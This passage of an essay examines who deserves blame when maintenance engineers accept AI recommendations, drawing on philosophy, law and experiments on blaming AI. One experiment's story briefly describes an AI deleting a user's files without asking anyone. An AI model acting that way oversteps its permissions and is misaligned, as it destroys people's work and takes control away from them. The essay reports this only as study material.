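Suppose B maintained aircraft and his employer had trained him to accept an all-clear unless he noticed something unusual. Just culture would normally protect him, because his quick acceptance would be in line with his training and would not be gross negligence. Gross negligence requires an obvious risk, and he had just received an all-clear from a system his employer told him to trust.

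The answer is less clear if B's written training told him to read the oil report, but his managers praised him for clearing 60 recommendations a shift. The definition includes experience as well as training, and he had learned on the job that speed mattered more. It would be unfair to punish him alone for a habit his managers encouraged. He would have a much weaker case if they had repeatedly told him to slow down.

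Just culture protects only the individual, so the employer is still responsible for poor training and should not be able to use it to excuse careless maintenance. Poor training does not completely excuse the engineer either. In a manslaughter case, according to the CPS, inadequate training is irrelevant to whether the engineer breached his duty, but can be relevant to whether the breach was gross. An engineer in Texas who has sealed a document remains responsible for it, whatever his employer taught him about the software.

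Training would be no defence to dishonesty. Engineer C pasted the system's explanation into his notes but did not claim to have examined the gearbox. If he had written that he had compared the two months' spectra when he had not, he would have falsified a maintenance record. He could lose an aircraft licence for that, even if Engineer B, who wrote nothing, kept his.

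## Is an engineer who merely followed the system more to blame or less?

Courts, prosecutors and licensing boards can decide what to do about an engineer without settling how much moral blame he deserves. Engineer B, who accepted the 30-day estimate in 20 seconds, seems more to blame than Engineer A, who read the oil report and compared the spectra. But B knew less than A, and ignorance is often an excuse.

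Engineer D's plant allows him 30 seconds for each alert, but an oil report takes two minutes to read. At 30 seconds each, he could face 960 alerts in an eight-hour shift. D accepts the same recommendation as A and B, and his log entry looks almost the same as B's.

### Why deference might be worse

An employer could let the system run the conveyor until it raises an alarm. The employer has an engineer review the system's recommendations because he can notice things the system cannot detect, and the worker beside the gearbox depends on him to do so. B had that job but accepted the recommendation without checking it. A colleague who saw "accepted" in the log might have assumed that someone had checked.

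Some professionals share this view. In an interview quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a physician said that if a psychiatrist sits back and trusts the machine, and the patient then dies by suicide, "it's still the psychiatrist's fault."

A check by B would have found nothing, which is a good reason not to blame him for the injury. We can still blame him for taking a risk with someone else's safety, as we blame a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The risk was small, since on the earlier figures listening to cleared gearboxes prevents about one failure for every 780 checked, but B could have reduced it with little effort.

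The objection that a good engineer ought to defer is harder to answer. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, argue that doctors will be obliged to defer to machines wherever machines produce better outcomes for patients than people doing the same task. By that reasoning, an engineer who overruled a better system on a hunch would be to blame. The argument is convincing about the forecast, since B had no better way to estimate the gearbox's remaining life. But the system never receives the oil report, so reading it is a different task, and deferring on the forecast does not excuse B from doing it.

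The argument therefore counts against B and clears A. It hardly applies to D, because his employer called him a reviewer but gave him no time to review anything.

### Why deference might be an excuse

The case for excusing B starts from the conditions for blame. Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person is responsible only if he knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. An operator who knows from the manual what a machine will do has control over it and is therefore responsible for it. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

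Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible.

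B did not know how the system had arrived at 30 days and could not have predicted that the figure would be wrong. He also claimed less than A, who put his name to the conclusion that the wear was steady. If A had misread the sidebands, that mistake would have been his own, whereas B added no mistake to the system's. An engineer who looked can also be worse off under the law of manslaughter, as the Rose case showed.

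But the responsibility gap does not fit the gearbox case well. Matthias is writing about machines that keep learning in use, not a model that the supplier trains once and then leaves alone. And B could control the conveyor, though not the estimate.

In a footnote about software that detects lung cancer, Matthias considers a similar arrangement, in which an expert verifies each diagnosis and takes responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because the software is meant for places that have no expert, and adds that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. A plant does have an expert, so that reply does not help B, but it is a fair warning to anyone who wants engineers to check everything.

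Sparrow and Hatherley reply to Matthias that uncertainty does not create a responsibility gap. Doctors never know for certain that a drug will work, and we judge them by whether prescribing it was reasonable given the information they had. Sparrow and Hatherley would judge reliance on AI the same way. If the system was reliable enough for its task and everyone did their job, there may be nobody to blame, as when a patient has an allergic reaction that no one could have anticipated.

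This seems right about A, who was careful and unlucky. It does not help B much, because he could have read the oil report, and his ignorance is a much weaker excuse than D's.

### Blame for a judgement and blame for a habit

It may be a mistake to rank A and B on a single scale of blame. A is responsible for judging that steady sidebands and clean oil justified leaving this gearbox running. B made no judgement about the gearbox, but he is responsible for an earlier choice, perhaps made months before, to stop reading reports whenever the system gave the all-clear. Similarly, we blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel for setting off tired, because he has no control at the moment of the crash.

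This explains how B can be at fault even though nothing on his screen was alarming when he clicked. It also means that what he knew when he formed the habit matters. He may have known that the system had a good record on new gearboxes, or that it never received the oil reports. An engineer who checked both points, and then decided to read the oil reports only for machines with people beside them, would have used his judgement in deciding when to defer. He would bear little blame if one of the other machines failed.

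But B may never have chosen to stop reading the reports. He could have started out reading every one, skipped a few in a busy week and, after a year of correct all-clears, stopped without noticing. If his colleagues did the same and his managers were happy with the pace, it is hard to say when he went wrong, and easier to fault the people who ran the plant. In D's case, they plainly made the choice for him when they set the 30-second limit.

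In the example, B is more to blame than A because he skipped an easy check that might have protected someone. But deferring to the system is not always worse than using independent judgement. Suppose A had read that the metal content of the oil had doubled, and left the gearbox running to avoid the trouble of stopping the line. He would have used independent judgement, but he would deserve far more blame than B because he knowingly left the worker in danger.

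### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, people tend to look first at whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

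Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the sequence. Two weeks later a headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press report mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control.

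Elish argues that the operators' mistakes made sense given what they could see. They were blamed for overriding an automatic system, whereas B would be blamed for failing to override one, so an engineer cannot avoid the crumple zone by always trusting the machine or always trusting himself. The railroad analyst at East Palestine was in a similar position when a broadcaster reported that he had dismissed an alert he never saw.

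The legal version of the problem is the "liability sink", a term Ryan and colleagues take from earlier work. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and colleagues worry that clinicians will be held legally liable for errors they have limited control over.

An English maintenance engineer is unlikely to have to pay the worker's damages himself. But a lawsuit can still harm him professionally and personally even if his employer pays, as *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out about clinicians. The paper adds that when liability stays with clinicians, software companies have little incentive to improve their products beyond what profit requires, and the same applies when it stays with engineers.

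How far the crumple zone excuses someone depends on what that person could control. D had no real control over anything and fits the description exactly. B had no control over the estimate, but he could have opened the report and stopped the conveyor. He therefore deserves some of the blame, though it would be unfair to give him all of it.

### Tracing responsibility to people and institutions

Porter and colleagues respond to both the responsibility gap and the crumple zone by considering causal, role, legal and moral responsibility separately. Under their conditions for blame, operators are excused if they could not practically have acted differently or lacked an adequate understanding of the situation.

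They add a test of whether a role was fair to assign. The employer should have stated the role clearly, it should suit the context, the person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unrealistic role is a driver who must take over instantly from a self-driving car. D's role is also unrealistic because he has 30 seconds to read a report that takes two minutes. His employer cannot fairly blame him for failing to judge the recommendation, although D could still be at fault if he ignored smoke from the gearbox or falsely recorded that he had checked it.

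The same questions then apply to the people who made earlier decisions. Someone at the plant set the time limit, someone left the oil reports out of the monitoring system, and someone at the supplier decided how confidently to display an estimate. Each of them may have had a duty, the power to act differently and good reason to foresee the danger. To illustrate the problem with not asking these questions, Porter and colleagues cite the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. She alone was criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company.

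They conclude that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless we allow it to "simply evaporate". That is right about duties, because somebody always had the job of choosing, testing and supervising the system, but it is less certain about blame. By their own conditions, the gearbox could break even if the supplier, employer and engineer had each met the standard expected of them. If so, the worker should still receive compensation, but nobody deserves blame.

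Ryan and colleagues reject the argument that a responsibility gap can be welcome because it spares individuals from blame. They argue that a vague allocation of responsibility exposes people to unfair blame later and makes it harder to learn from mistakes. They would rather set out everyone's tasks before the system goes into use. At D's plant, this would have listed the task of reading the oil report next to the 30 seconds available for it, and someone might have noticed the problem.

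### A causal model of avoidable and inevitable errors

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, try to make the attribution of responsibility mathematically exact. They measure how blameworthy it is to adopt a system by how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(φ = 1 | a) − P(φ = 1 | a′)}

Here *a* is the decision to use the system, *a′* is the decision to leave the work to people, and φ = 1 means the bad outcome happens. In the earlier gearbox figures, 20 in 10,000 gearboxes fail if the plant relies on all-clears and none fail if engineers inspect every one, so the score, δ, is 0.002. This score concerns the employer's decision to adopt the system, not B's click. It is then reduced to allow for any savings, so the employer's savings can offset a risk that falls on the worker.

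For individual errors, they consider a system that decides alone when it is confident and passes the case to a human when it is not. An error is avoidable if a human working without the system would have decided correctly, and inevitable if the human would have made the same error. They attribute avoidable errors to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases on. They attribute inevitable errors to the human if the system passed the case on, and otherwise to the AI and the designer.

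Their test used chest X-rays, with a stronger neural network standing in for the doctor. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable and 85 inevitable. The system had referred only two of the inevitable ones to the stand-in doctor, which was therefore responsible for just those two. Much depends on the designer, because an overconfident system never refers the cases it gets wrong.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's rule for the human is harder to accept, because it depends only on what he would have done on his own. An engineer is not to blame for missing a fault so well hidden that no competent engineer would have found it, even if the decision was his. Some inevitable errors do deserve blame, since a careless engineer would have missed even an obvious fault on his own. The rule doesn't distinguish between these cases. A better test would be what a competent person would have done with the time and information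 available.

The model also gives poor results when an engineer defers to the system. Suppose he hears grinding and would have inspected the gearbox if he had been working alone, but accepts the all-clear because he trusts the system more than his ears. The error was avoidable, so on a literal reading the AI and the designer are responsible and he is not, even though he abandoned his own better judgement. The same reading would make him responsible for a fault he could never have found.

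It is also not always clear which errors were avoidable. Without the system, an engineer might have read the oil report, found it normal and left the gearbox running, in which case the failure on day nine would have happened anyway. But a plant without the system might have inspected every gearbox, which the earlier figures support, and prevented the failure.

### Whom do people blame in experiments?

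Many people blame software, even though philosophers can argue that it cannot deserve blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in an online experiment. Each judged two of four stories about generative AI, which involved a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself.

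Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One of them gave it 65% of the fault for deleting files without asking anyone. Participants' belief that AI can plan or feel was at most weakly related to how much they blamed it, so they did not seem to blame it because they thought of it as a person.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had given identical first answers about the leaked manuscript, in which an editor had used an AI system on an author's unpublished work. Their second answers were quite different:

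| Share of fault (%) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One participant's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Another's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| The remaining participant's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

In the top row of second answers, the deployer takes on all of the AI's share. In the next row, everyone's share grows in proportion. In the last row, the victim and the user take on the AI's share and some of the deployer's. If a court reduced damages by the victim's share of the fault, a victim with an injury worth £100,000 would receive £90,000 in the top row and £75,000 in the last.

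Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage". If the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If everyone's share may instead grow in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). It leaked to the user, whose position is closest to the engineer's, in 48 answers on the first measure and 16 on the second.

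The lower figure is safer to rely on, because the higher one counts it as leakage even when a participant only keeps the remaining parties' shares in proportion. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some people would probably have changed their answers anyway. Everyone learned that the AI could not bear fault, so there was no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list.

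Another of their results is more encouraging for D. Participants said whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it had the capacity to do so. When they credited one party with more of these than another, they gave it at least as much of the fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. D had the obligation but not the capacity, while B had both, so people might well blame D less if they knew about his 30 seconds, which the log does not show.

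None of the four stories was about maintenance, and none included an employer who told the user how fast to work. The participants also answered without lawyers or other jurors. In England, a judge rather than a jury would normally decide the injured worker's claim.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

Another set of experiments tests whether people judge a professional more harshly for following AI advice or for rejecting it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

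Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with new American participants and added German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The average ratings were as follows, with an evident misprint of 60.07 corrected to 6.07:

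| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. The replication found the same pattern, but the gap among Americans shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. For non-standard advice, Tacconelli and colleagues found accepting and rejecting statistically equivalent. Their test counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. For the Americans, that is about 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.71-point gap for standard advice. The American data do rule out a difference that large, but the much smaller sample of physicians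 does not rule out one of nearly 0.7 points in favour of accepting.

The results suggest that an engineer who follows the system when it recommends normal practice will seem more reasonable than one who rejects its recommendation. The closest equivalent to rejecting standard advice is ignoring an alarm that calls for a routine repair. An engineer who rejects an all-clear and inspects the gearbox does not usually injure anybody, so people rarely have an accident to judge him by, though they may complain about the delay, as the dairy operator's colleagues did.

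Tobia and colleagues note that the doctor who accepted the advice made the same mistake as the AI, while the doctor who rejected it overruled a system that was right. People may judge a mistake less harshly when the AI made it too, which could explain part of the effect. That would give an engineer a selfish reason to defer, much like the "cover" that Harris and Yellen suspected among truck technicians. Hindsight cannot explain the difference between accepting and rejecting, since every participant knew that the patient had come to harm.

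These experiments cannot show whether people would blame B more than A, because both men accepted the advice, and the researchers varied what the doctor decided but not whether he had checked anything first. They also measured how reasonable a decision seemed, not how much blame the doctor deserved. Their patient had a doctor of her own, whereas the worker beside the conveyor may never have heard of the engineer. The experiments do show that agreeing with the system is often safer than disagreeing for an engineer who wants to avoid criticism, but not whether anyone would give him credit for reading the oil report.
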